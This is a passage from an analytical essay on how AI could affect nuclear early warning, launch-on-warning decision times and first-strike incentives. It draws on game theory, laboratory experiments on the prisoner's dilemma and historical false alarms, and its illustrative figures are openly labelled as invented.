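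The September request calls for alerts, each with a confidence score, that can be used whether an analyst takes part in every step, a person only supervises, or the workflow is fully automated. Military Times presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where an automated response might mean firing an interceptor. But the same alerts could reach the conference in which officers advise the president on a nuclear attack, and nobody there may know how much human checking the alerts received.

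### The conference and the president

When the data suggest an attack, the American command system holds a series of secure conferences linking the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. The first conferences assess the warning. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response, and a final conference oversees the transmission of any order. Everyone follows a script, partly for speed and partly so that nobody skips a check.

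A president who decides to retaliate chooses from options in a briefcase that a military aide always keeps near him, and proves his identity with codes on a card. Most of the options come from a library of plans, although Strategic Command can adapt them to the crisis. This preparation lets the president decide within minutes, but he would mostly be choosing among plans that other people wrote before the crisis.

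Hays suggests that software could help by modelling how a war might escalate, simulating the enemy's reactions and suggesting options the staff had missed. For nuclear decisions, this remains a proposal. The closest documented project is more general. Defense Daily's *DoD Wants Generative AI Solutions To Aid Joint Planning* reports a request for generative AI to help the armed services write joint operational plans faster. AI could also affect nuclear advice indirectly, through systems adjacent to the nuclear ones. This worries Shanahan, who considers AI's adoption in those adjacent systems almost certain.

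It is uncertain whether such tools would give a leader more time. Hays argues that if the data were clearer earlier, more people could take part in a longer conference, but he also cites experts who fear that automated decision aids at this stage would make a miscalculation more likely. The outcome depends on whether officials use the minutes they save to question the warning or act on the machine's output as soon as it appears.

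The president faces this deadline only under launch on warning. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first nuclear explosions or ride out the whole attack. Hays uses "launch under attack" only for launching after the first explosions, a narrower meaning than is common in US documents. Waiting for an explosion, which GPS satellites carry sensors to detect, would remove most doubt about the warning, but by then the first warheads may have destroyed missiles or command posts.

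### From the order to the launch

The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the president's decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. They send it simultaneously by radio, satellite and aircraft. Aircraft trailing long antennas reach submerged submarines with very low frequency signals, which penetrate seawater. Crews check the order against sealed codes, and two people must confirm it and act on it independently.

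The United States deliberately made some steps in the launch process slow. Most of its nuclear weapons have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming them without an authenticated code. Hays says that software might improve the checks on these codes or detect anomalies, but that software that was corrupted or fed false data could defeat the checks. Many of these safeguards would be obstacles for a designer who aimed only to minimise response time.

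The three kinds of force also face different deadlines. Missiles in silos can respond fast, but nobody can disable one that was launched by mistake. Bombers can take off on a warning and still turn back. Hidden submarines are under much less time pressure. The shortage of time is therefore mainly a problem for silo missiles, and for leaders and command posts that might not survive the first warheads.

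Cybersecurity is another use for AI at this stage. Many older nuclear command systems are analogue, which protects them from some modern cyberattacks, but the United States is replacing them with digital equipment or connecting them to it. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is developing software agents to defend critical networks autonomously. Such agents might find a jammed or compromised link and reroute messages faster than human operators could. They would have no part in the decision to give an order, but a faulty agent could block or delay a genuine order.

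American officials rule out a launch without human action. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. General Cotton went further in March 2025, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Taken literally, his promise would put a person between the warning software and the president, as well as between the president and the missiles. Cotton also spoke of needing to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests most of the work still lay ahead.

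### Adding up the minutes

Hays gives the order of these steps but not the time each one takes, so some of the times in this example are invented. Suppose the alert takes four minutes, the upper figure for China's satellites. If assessing the warning and convening the conference take three more minutes, and transmitting the order and launching take another four, the system uses 11 minutes, not including the leader's deliberation.

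| Attack | Warning time (minutes) | Used by the system | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental, upper estimate | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Intercontinental, lower estimate | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Submarine 1,000 km away | 7.5 | 11 | None: 3.5 too few |
| Neighbour 500 km away | 5.3 | 11 | None: 5.7 too few |

If Hays counts warning from the first detection instead of the launch, the intercontinental cases gain up to a minute and a half.

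If better software saved two minutes, decision time in the longest intercontinental case would rise from 19 minutes to 21, which would change little. In the shortest, it would rise from four minutes to six, which might allow time to hear from one more adviser or check one more sensor. In an attack from a submarine or a neighbouring country, the leader would still have no time to decide. The alert alone would take four of the 5.3 minutes available in an attack from a neighbour, leaving just over a minute for every other step.

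Faster software therefore matters most to a state that barely has time to launch on warning. A state with only five minutes would need larger changes, such as deciding in advance how to respond, or giving up launch on warning and making its forces able to survive an attack. Different invented figures would move the boundary, but as long as the human steps take minutes, processing data a few seconds faster will not give leaders time to decide in the shortest attacks.

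### Russia's warning network

American missiles take about as long to reach Russia as Russian missiles do to reach the United States. Korda notes that Russia, like the United States, relies on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before authorising retaliation. The Perimeter system shows that the Soviet Union was also interested in automating the later steps.

None of this establishes how many minutes of warning Russia's sensors would give its leaders, or whether its officers now use machine-learning software to classify launches. Shanahan's statement that he saw no evidence of plans to use AI directly in nuclear command also covers Russia. But governments keep these systems secret, so a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

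### China's early warning counterstrike

China is changing its position more visibly. The Pentagon's December 2025 report says China is pursuing an "early warning counterstrike" capability and describes it as similar to launch on warning. If an attack gave 15 to 30 minutes' warning and the alert came after three to four minutes, 11 to 27 minutes would remain to assess the attack, decide on a response, transmit the order and launch.

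The satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, matching the Earth's rotation. The Heritage Foundation, citing the report, says China probably launched two more in 2024 and early 2025. Andrew Erickson (2025), summarising the same report, says large ground radars can probably detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away and pass the data to commanders. Together, the satellites and radars would let China check one warning against the other, as the United States and Russia do.

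A counterstrike also needs missiles that are ready to fire. In December 2024 China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. The Pentagon concluded that this showed China could launch several silo missiles rapidly, "as required" for such a counterstrike (Washington Times, 2025). The Pentagon also thinks China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos in its three new fields, which can hold up to 320.

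The readiness of this force is in doubt. Korda and his colleagues study the silo fields in commercial satellite images and have not found enough evidence to confirm that China has loaded more than 100 silos, although the Pentagon may be relying on intelligence they cannot see. The Pentagon's report also says that corruption in procurement contributed to faults such as malfunctioning silo lids. A stuck lid can delay a launch long enough to cancel out the extra time gained from satellite warning.

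El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China has deployed only about 34 of its roughly 620 warheads and keeps the rest in storage. A silo missile without a warhead cannot be used in a counterstrike within minutes. If the Pentagon's missile count and the institute's warhead estimate are both right, China has built much of what it needs to launch on warning but keeps most of its force unready to do so.

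China's motives are also disputed. Many in Washington see the growth of its arsenal as a break with its long policy of minimal deterrence. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have depended on whom China's leaders saw as the main adversary. If so, China could want a faster response to protect its force from the United States, without intending to attack first. American planners would still have to allow for China being able to launch within minutes.

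### Ninety seconds

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing write that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their study is one of more than 100 recent Chinese studies examined in a *New York Times* investigation, which La Nouvelle Tribune summarises in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

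This is a conjecture about what American technology might do, and the starting figure looks doubtful. Hays gives fifteen to thirty minutes as the total warning time for an intercontinental attack. A process that used all of it could not support launch on warning, so the researchers may be confusing the time available with the time the process takes. The 90 seconds would also have to cover the conference, the president's choice and his authentication, and computer analysis of the data does not by itself make those steps quick.

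A process that could finish in 90 seconds need not lead to a launch 90 seconds after an alert. In an attack with 20 minutes' warning, a president with very fast staff and communications could wait much longer before deciding, or could launch much sooner. An opponent who knows only that the system has become faster cannot tell which the president would do.

China's use of AI in nuclear warning is also unclear. According to *Страх в Китай*, a Bulgarian account of the same investigation, Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI could help protect the country's nuclear forces, while other Chinese researchers warn that commanders might trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. This research does not show that China's warning centres use machine-learning software.

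Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the *Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. The Pentagon classifies its directives on certifying nuclear command systems, so outsiders cannot learn what tests a learning system would have to pass. Shanahan warns that the mere perception of AI in nuclear command could be destabilising. Chinese planners cannot verify the 90-second figure, and the US government, which relies on ambiguity to deter attack, has little reason to correct it.

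## How faster response changes the incentive to strike first

A missile in a silo can escape a first strike if it launches before the enemy's warhead arrives. The table of losses in the simultaneous game does not account for this possibility. Modeling it requires two times, both measured from the enemy's launch. The flight time, *T*, is the time until the first warheads arrive, and the response latency, *L*, is the time until the defender's missiles leave their silos. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the attacker's warheads hit empty silos.

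### The chance of launching in time

No government knows its own response latency, *L*, exactly, because a radar operator may want a second look or the president may be hard to reach. The useful quantity is therefore π, the chance that the missiles leave before the warheads arrive. Suppose *L* is equally likely to fall at any point between 10 and 20 minutes, the flight takes 15, and the leader is certain to order a launch once officers have confirmed the warning. Then π is 0.5. Software that cuts three minutes from every response shifts the range to 7–17 minutes and raises π to 0.8. If the leader would give the order only half the time, the same software would raise π only from 0.25 to 0.4, and no gain in speed could raise it above 0.5.

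The retaliation an attacker should expect, on average, is then:

expected retaliation = π × (whole force) + (1 − π) × (force surviving ride-out)

A hypothetical state has 1,000 warheads, 600 on submarines at sea and 400 in silos. If it rides out an attack, it keeps all 600 at sea and a tenth of those in silos, or 640 in total. If faster response raises π from 0.5 to 0.8, the retaliation an attacker should expect rises from 820 warheads to 928, or by 13 per cent. A smaller state has 100 warheads, all on land, of which about 15 would survive an attack. For this state, the same gain in speed raises the expected retaliation from 57.5 warheads to 83, or by 44 per cent.

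These averages understate how much more the small state depends on speed. It never fires its average of 83 warheads, because it either launches all 100 in time or is left with 15. If it takes 50 warheads to inflict unacceptable damage, the large state can do so even when its launch fails, but the small state can do so only when its launch succeeds. Nikita Lalwani told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a secure second strike requires a substantial part of the force to survive any potential attack and to endure through a crisis. A quick launch gives the small state a deterrent but not a secure second strike, because only 15 of its warheads survive if the launch fails.

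A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how strongly this affects the attacker. The paper compares nuclear deterrence with a race to build advanced AI, and asks how valuable a disarmed enemy would have to be before a first strike broke even. If *q* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attack itself, the answer is:

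break-even prize = (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / *q*

A strike disarms the small state only if that state fails to launch in time, so *q* is at most 1 − π. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, raising π from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers *q* from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the break-even prize from 1,020 to 4,050. Against the large state, *q* is close to zero however fast that state responds, because its submarines survive, and no realistic prize would be big enough to justify a strike.

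### What speed does to the critical probability

In the earlier table of losses, a state lost 60 by striking an enemy that was waiting (*a*), 80 if both struck (*c*) and 100 by waiting while the enemy struck (*b*), which gave a critical probability of 0.75. Striking was attractive partly because it would destroy missiles that the enemy could otherwise fire back. If the enemy is certain to launch them in time, the strike no longer destroys them, and *a* might rise to 95 and *c* to 97. The critical probability then becomes 95/98, or about 0.97. If the losses change in proportion to π, the values in between are as follows.

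| Enemy's chance of launching in time (π) | *a* | *c* | Critical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 88.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 88 | 93.6 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 95 | 97 | 0.97 |

The fast defender also has less reason to strike first. A leader who trusts his forces to launch on warning can wait for the warning. If his loss from being attacked while waiting falls from 100 to 85, because he keeps missiles he would otherwise have lost, his own critical probability rises from 0.75 to 0.92, even if the enemy's forces have not changed. Faster response on one side can therefore reduce both sides' incentive to strike first, at least when warnings are true.

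Faster response reduces the incentive to strike first only if the enemy believes in it. Submarines at sea are fairly convincing evidence of a second-strike capability. A test in which several missiles leave their silos in quick succession, like China's in December 2024, shows that the missiles can launch quickly, but not that a leader would decide within minutes. Speed also helps an attacker. A command system that can plan and transmit a retaliatory launch in fewer minutes can do the same for a first strike, with fewer preparations for the other side to notice. Seeing such a system may lead an opponent to require a higher probability of attack before he strikes first, but it may also raise his estimate of that probability.

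### Reaction lags in economic theory

Economists have studied the same mechanism in a more general form, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players repeat that game over a fixed period, and either can switch from cooperating to defecting at any moment. The player who defects first has an advantage only until the other notices and responds, so a shorter reaction lag reduces the gain from defecting first.

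Theorists disagree about what follows. Some divide the period into many short stages and reason backward from the last. Both players defect in the last stage because nobody can punish them afterwards, so they have no reason to cooperate in the stage before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage. They therefore defect from the start, whether the period has ten stages or ten thousand.

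Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as an infinitely fine grid of moments. The backward argument then cannot begin, because no moment comes immediately before the last one. For games similar to the prisoner's dilemma, they repeatedly discard any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. The only outcome that survives is cooperation throughout.

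Bergin and Macleod (1993) reach a less comforting result in *Continuous Time Repeated Games*. In their model a player cannot reverse an action for a brief interval, and they shrink that interval towards zero. The possible outcomes still include almost any pattern of play that gives each player at least the payoff from constant mutual defection. Fast reactions therefore allow cooperation in this model but do not guarantee it. Cooperation is likewise not guaranteed in the simultaneous launch game, where mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when the critical probability is 0.97.

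### A test with sixty-second games

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested these predictions on undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They paired the students anonymously for 60 seconds at a time, then shuffled the pairs. When both players cooperated, each earned 10 points a minute. When only one defected, the defector earned 14 or 18 points a minute, depending on the version, and the other player earned nothing. When both defected, each earned 4 or 8 points a minute.

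Some students played continuously, which meant they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other player's switches almost instantly. Others could switch only at eight fixed steps during the minute, and a third group chose once. Once behaviour had settled, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89 per cent with continuous play, 25 per cent with eight steps and zero with a single choice. Even in the version with the greatest temptation to defect and the mildest penalty for mutual defection, the rate was 81 per cent with continuous play and zero with eight steps.

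The payoffs explain much of the difference. In the version that gave 18 points a minute for defecting alone and 4 for mutual defection, the first player to defect gained 8 points a minute over cooperation until the other reacted. After that, both lost 6 points a minute compared with cooperation. The initial gain was 0.08 points with the typical human lag of about 0.6 seconds, and a full point with the 7.5-second lag in the eight-step game. Against a partner who would otherwise have cooperated to the end, defecting first was therefore worthwhile only in the last 1.4 seconds with the short lag, but in the last 17.5 seconds with the long one.

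Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from two to 60. Cooperation never took hold with two or four, and the rate fell almost in a straight line as the lag grew. They had derived a formula for it. If *x* is the payoff for defecting alone, *y* the payoff for mutual defection and τ the lag as a fraction of the period, the predicted median rate is:

cooperation rate = 1 − √2 × *x*τ / (10 − *y*)

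With *x* at 18 and *y* at 4, the formula predicts 47 per cent for a lag of one eighth, where the students reached 50, and 93 per cent for a lag of one sixtieth. Friedman and Oprea chose the strategies behind the formula partly because they resembled what the first students did, so its success in the later sessions is better evidence than its fit to the first ones. They also note that other equilibria give different predictions.

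A later experiment by Calford and Oprea (2017), *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, came closer to the theory's assumptions by removing the natural delay in people's reactions. It used a game in which players choose when to act, and they behaved very differently without any delay than they did in fixed steps. Standard theory predicted that restoring the delay would bring back the fixed-step results completely. This happened in some settings, but in general behaviour moved gradually towards the fixed-step pattern as the delay grew.

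### Where the laboratory differs from a crisis

The students could undo their mistakes. When one of them broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the player who had defected switched back first in 82 per cent of cases, and the pair eventually resumed cooperation in 85 per cent. Some seemed to defect briefly to see whether their partner was paying attention. A government cannot test an opponent this way with nuclear weapons, because a missile launch cannot be undone. Friedman and Oprea did not study actions that commit a player even temporarily, leaving that case for future work.

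In the experiment, the gain from betrayal accumulated second by second, so every reduction in the lag reduced it. A nuclear defender, by contrast, gets most of the benefit once it can launch its missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. Missiles that leave ten minutes before the warheads arrive are no safer than missiles that leave one minute before. A fast response also doesn't undo any of the damage to cities, so it works only if the prospect of retaliation prevents the attack.

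The last few seconds of each game may be the best comparison with a severe crisis. Cooperation was nearly universal for most of the minute but collapsed at the end, when players had little time left to benefit from it. Fast reactions shortened this final phase but did not remove it. A leader who believes that war will begin within the hour is in a similar position to the players in those last seconds.

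The students also saw exactly what their partners did, whereas early-warning officers see heat traces and radar tracks, which they can misread. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that if players observe each other perfectly, reacting sooner helps cooperation in the same way as caring more about the future, but if they see only imperfect signs and care a great deal about the future, shortening the time between moves or the delay in reports makes cooperation harder. Over a short interval players collect less evidence, so they have more trouble telling a betrayal from bad luck.

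Experimental evidence on this point is less clear. In *Cooperative Institutions*, Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) varied the delay of information in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect signals. Subjects earned significantly more without the delay, which standard models cannot explain. Even limited communication between players raised earnings in every condition. People may therefore handle fast, noisy information better than the theory predicts, although subjects who misread a signal lost only a little money.

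Players can also sustain cooperation by responding slowly. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, studied players whose information arrives late and at unpredictable times, and constructed equilibria in which the players wait before responding so that most of the late information has time to come in. Riding out an attack before retaliating is the nuclear version of this strategy, and the threat of it deters as long as the ability to retaliate survives the delay.

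### How an attacker wins back the time

An attacker can respond to a faster defender by shortening the missile's flight time. In the example with latencies between 7 and 17 minutes, reducing the flight time from 15 minutes to 12 cuts π, the defender's chance of launching in time, from 0.8 back to 0.5. This cancels the whole gain from the defender's software. Just by moving a submarine to 1,000 kilometres away, where the flight takes about seven and a half minutes, the attacker can reduce π to 0.05. At that range, π was zero before the software improvement.

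*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones as technologies that leave less time to respond. A fast missile on a low path does this by shortening *T*. A cruise missile is slower, taking more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour. But if radar first detects it five minutes from its target, detection alone has used up most of that hour, and *L* is longer than *T* almost regardless of what the computers do afterwards.

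Attacks on sensors and command posts also lengthen *L*. If the loss of a satellite made officers wait three more minutes for radar, the defender's latency would return to between 10 and 20 minutes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems and the nuclear weapons themselves especially quickly. But blinding a warning system is itself a sign of attack, so the attacker loses some of the surprise. The sign is harder to interpret in a conventional war. Horowitz points out that some nuclear and conventional command systems overlap, so conventional fighting could put nuclear command at risk. A raid meant to disrupt an air campaign might then look like preparation for a first strike.

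Between close neighbours, the human steps alone take longer than the missile's flight, so π stays near zero however fast the software is. The defender then has to either take people out of the sequence, as in automatic retaliation, or stop depending on launching in time.

### Tracking launchers and submarines

To stop depending on a fast launch, a state needs weapons that the enemy cannot find. Mobile missile launchers and submarines have served this purpose for decades, but AI might help an attacker locate them. Suppose the attacker learns to track half of the submarines belonging to the large state in the example. The number of warheads surviving ride-out falls from 640 to 340. With π at 0.5, expected retaliation drops from 820 to 670, and the state would have to raise π to about 0.73 to restore it. Each increase of 0.1 in π now adds 66 warheads instead of 36, so the attacker's better tracking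 nearly doubles what the state gains from responding faster. *Against racing to AGI* says that nuclear states would likely move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

Horowitz describes how the tracking might work. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods, while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence fast enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, a state could detect passing submarines with sensors placed in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. AI could also help decide where to search. The US Office of Naval Research set up Task Force Ocean to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than people do.

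Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, state that a disarming attack must find the launchers and track them until weapons arrive. A single sighting is not enough because a launcher can move. Suppose the attacker needs ten minutes to process a sighting and fire, the missile flies for 20 minutes, and the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. When the warhead arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the sighting, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, covering that area takes at least 44 warheads. Software that eliminated the ten-minute delay would reduce the number to about 20 per launcher. Roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go, and correcting the warhead's course in flight would change the calculation much more.

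The attacker also has to find nearly all of the launchers at once. If a state has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 50 is under 8 per cent. At 99 per cent it is about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. Whether one surviving missile would deter an attack depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Horowitz thinks most attackers would hesitate because so much could go wrong when the enemy is actively trying to hide.

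He is even more sceptical about transparent oceans. An underwater drone that follows a submarine has to be quiet and carry enough power in a small hull to run for a long time. Seawater also makes it hard for the drone to report the submarine's position soon enough to be useful. Even tracking British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that the attacker would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

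A defender can also deceive the software that tracks its forces. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that specially prepared false data could make neural networks misidentify their inputs with high confidence, and that there was no known solution. An attacker could not be sure how its tracking software would handle unfamiliar decoys, and could hardly test the software on the enemy's real forces without revealing itself.

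AI might make nuclear forces harder to destroy. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed bombers or submarines, which could stay out for months, could give states with few nuclear platforms a more reliable second strike than vessels that must often return to base. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, although outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment. The US Air Force, by contrast, chose to keep a crew in its B-21 bomber when it carries nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an enemy could hack an uncrewed platform or its owner could lose control of it, and most governments are reluctant to accept that risk with a nuclear weapon.

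Analysts disagree about how much AI could change nuclear deterrence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could undermine deterrence between great powers. An article on the security website Lawfare treats nuclear deterrence as the most important element of the race to build AI with general human abilities, which makes it important to know whether such AI would disrupt deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype, such as the idea that the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI could open windows of opportunity for a disarming strike.

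Part of the disagreement is about how quickly each side can adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated research, an attacker might find new ways to defeat these forces faster than their owner could modify them. This argument is weaker where the attack also depends on slow construction. A network of undersea sensors would take years to build, and the opponent might notice the work on the seabed. The opponent would have much less warning of a better algorithm applied to satellites already in orbit.

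Current evidence supports sceptics who doubt that a disarming strike would succeed, especially against submarines. But a government may start rushing its decisions without proof that its submarines can be found, and its fear of losing them can grow faster than the enemy's ability to find them.

### Acting before the launch

Military planners call anything done to stop a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because earlier events are on the left of a timeline. This can include sabotage, cyber interference or a strike on the launcher. To act in time, a state has to predict the launch from signs such as fuelling, troop movements and radio traffic, and software that finds patterns in large amounts of data seems well suited to this. A successful prediction would give the defender more time to respond than the missile's flight time, but it would also tempt the defender to attack an enemy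 that had not yet fired.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American nuclear first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* argues that bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

The effect of a prediction depends on the critical probability of the leader who receives it. Suppose a leader in a crisis puts the chance of an enemy attack at 5 per cent. His software detects 90 per cent of real preparations and wrongly reports an attack in 1 per cent of cases where none is coming. After an alert, the chance of attack is about 83 per cent. That would persuade a leader with a critical probability of 75 per cent to strike first, but not one whose critical probability was 97 per cent because the enemy was certain to launch before its forces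 were hit. The same software is therefore much more dangerous when the other side's forces are vulnerable.

A leader who receives such an alert has options other than attack. With several hours' notice, he can send submarines to sea, move launchers out of their garrisons and disperse his deputies. These steps increase the number of weapons that would survive an enemy attack and reduce his need to act quickly. However, the enemy's software will probably detect these movements too, and they may look much like preparations for a first strike.

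### Non-nuclear weapons and the first strike

Non-nuclear weapons also affect how vulnerable a nuclear force is. In *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go* (2023), a seminar at the Australian National University on first-strike incentives, Ben Zala proposed that states can properly assess AI in nuclear command only in the context of the growing prominence of a much wider set of "strategic non-nuclear capabilities". The term usually covers missile defences, precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber operations. Zala wanted to separate the risks that AI poses and examine how states might use it to make nuclear relationships more stable again.

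Missile defence can make a small state depend completely on the speed of its response, even when the defence has no connection to nuclear command. Suppose an attacker can stop 20 warheads. A large state with 640 warheads left after riding out an attack would still land 620. A small state with 15 left would land none, but if it launched its full force of 100 in time, 80 would get through.

Conventional missiles affect the calculation differently. A paper from the Royal Australian Air Force argues that AI could make non-nuclear disarming strikes faster and more accurate, and that if both sides could cripple each other this way, the resulting "mutually assured debilitation" could strengthen stability without threatening humankind. The idea has some appeal if the targets are airfields and factories. But if they include nuclear forces, the attacker may hope that the victim will hesitate to answer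 a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, an even chance of escaping retaliation lowered the critical probability from 0.75 to 0.56. Meanwhile, the victim would be losing nuclear weapons by the hour and would have to decide whether to use the rest while it still could.

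## False alarms and the cost of reacting quickly

Launch on warning protects a state's missiles only if the warning is true. Waiting for better evidence makes a mistaken launch less likely but uses up minutes the leader may need. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter well but poses an awful choice whenever a warning arrives. He also insisted that accidents do not cause wars by themselves, because somebody still has to decide to attack. So that person's knowledge and fear of waiting matter as much as the original accident.

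### Two kinds of error

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. In Schelling's example, an operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Better equipment can reduce both kinds of error, but with a given sensor, reducing one kind increases the other.

Suppose a satellite gives each heat source a score, and software sounds an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Missile launches usually score higher than sunlit clouds or forest fires, but the scores overlap. One threshold might detect 99 per cent of launches and give one false alarm in 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold to detect 99.9 per cent of launches would produce a false alarm about every six months. Raising the threshold until false alarms came only once in a million hours, or about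 every 114 years, would increase the share of launches missed from 1 per cent to 3.3 per cent.

A government can also reduce errors by waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack, but this leaves its leader less time to decide. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use estimates from the 1980s of how much time each superpower's leader would have. For an intercontinental attack on the United States, the most likely figure is about 20 minutes if the leader relies on satellites or radar alone and 15 if the leader waits for both. For Russia the figures are 16 and 11, so waiting takes about five minutes in either country. If nearby submarines attacked, an American president would have about three minutes to decide using one kind of sensor and almost none if he waited for the other.

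### How likely an attack is after an alarm

A sensor that detects 99 per cent of attacks can still be wrong almost every time it sounds an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once an alarm has sounded. If *p* is the chance of an attack in a given hour before the alarm, *d* the chance that the sensor detects a real attack and *f* the chance of a false alarm in that hour, then:

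P(attack | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The estimate *p* is called the prior. With *d* at 0.99, *f* at 1 in 100,000 and a peacetime prior of 1 in 100 million, the probability of an attack after an alarm is about 0.1 per cent, so about 999 in 1,000 such alarms would be false. In a crisis, the leader might raise the prior to 1 in 10,000 an hour, which adds up to about 3 per cent over 13 days, the length usually given for the Cuban missile crisis. The same alarm would then mean a 91 per cent chance of attack. A leader whose critical probability is 75 per cent, as in the earlier example, would wait in peacetime but launch in the crisis.

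The crisis result depends on the prior probability of attack and the false-alarm rate, and nobody can measure either well. If the prior were 1 in a million, the probability of attack after the alarm would be 9 per cent instead of 91. The false-alarm rate may also rise, because forces on alert move about more and operators look harder for signs of attack. If it rose tenfold, the 91 per cent would fall to 50. Schelling expected that when forces are on extraordinary alert, misunderstandings and false alarms would be more frequent and people would be more likely to take them seriously.

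### A second sensor and a shared classifier

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose a radar detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000. It is a much worse detector than the satellite, but false alarms from both at once would be extremely rare.

| | Prior, per hour | After the satellite alarm | After both alarms |
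|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 99.99% |

A radar warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, because the radar is 990 times as likely to report an attack when there is one as when there isn't. This is why the United States and Russia check satellite warnings against radar.

The gain disappears if the same software classifies the data from both sensors and makes the same mistake with each. The second alarm then always follows the first, whether or not an attack is under way, so it adds no information and the peacetime probability of an attack stays at 0.1 per cent. Partial dependence also removes much of the gain. If the shared fault causes a false radar alarm after one in ten false satellite alarms, the peacetime probability of an attack after both alarms is about 1 per cent instead of 50 per cent. If it does so after one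 in 100, the probability is 8 per cent.

Two separate classifiers may still make the same errors if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. An officer who sees two alarms therefore needs to know whether they came from separate processing as well as separate sensors.

### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland gave a false warning of a large missile attack. It had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, and its designers had not programmed the computer to recognise such reflections. Officers doubted the warning within minutes, partly because they thought a Soviet attack very unlikely while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

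The failures of 1979 and 1980 happened in the computers that processed and displayed the warnings. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks. It took about six minutes to establish that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. According to Common Dreams (2016), Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile forces, had scrambled its bombers before it learned of the mistake. In June 1980, a faulty chip put false numbers of incoming missiles on warning displays. Common Dreams also reports that the Pentagon woke President Carter's national security adviser. Officers noticed within minutes that the displays at different command posts did not match and that the sensors showed no attack.

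Adding more sensors would not have prevented either error, because the fault arose after the sensor data had been combined. Officers corrected both errors by going back to the separate sensors. That check becomes harder if software merges the data before anyone sees it.

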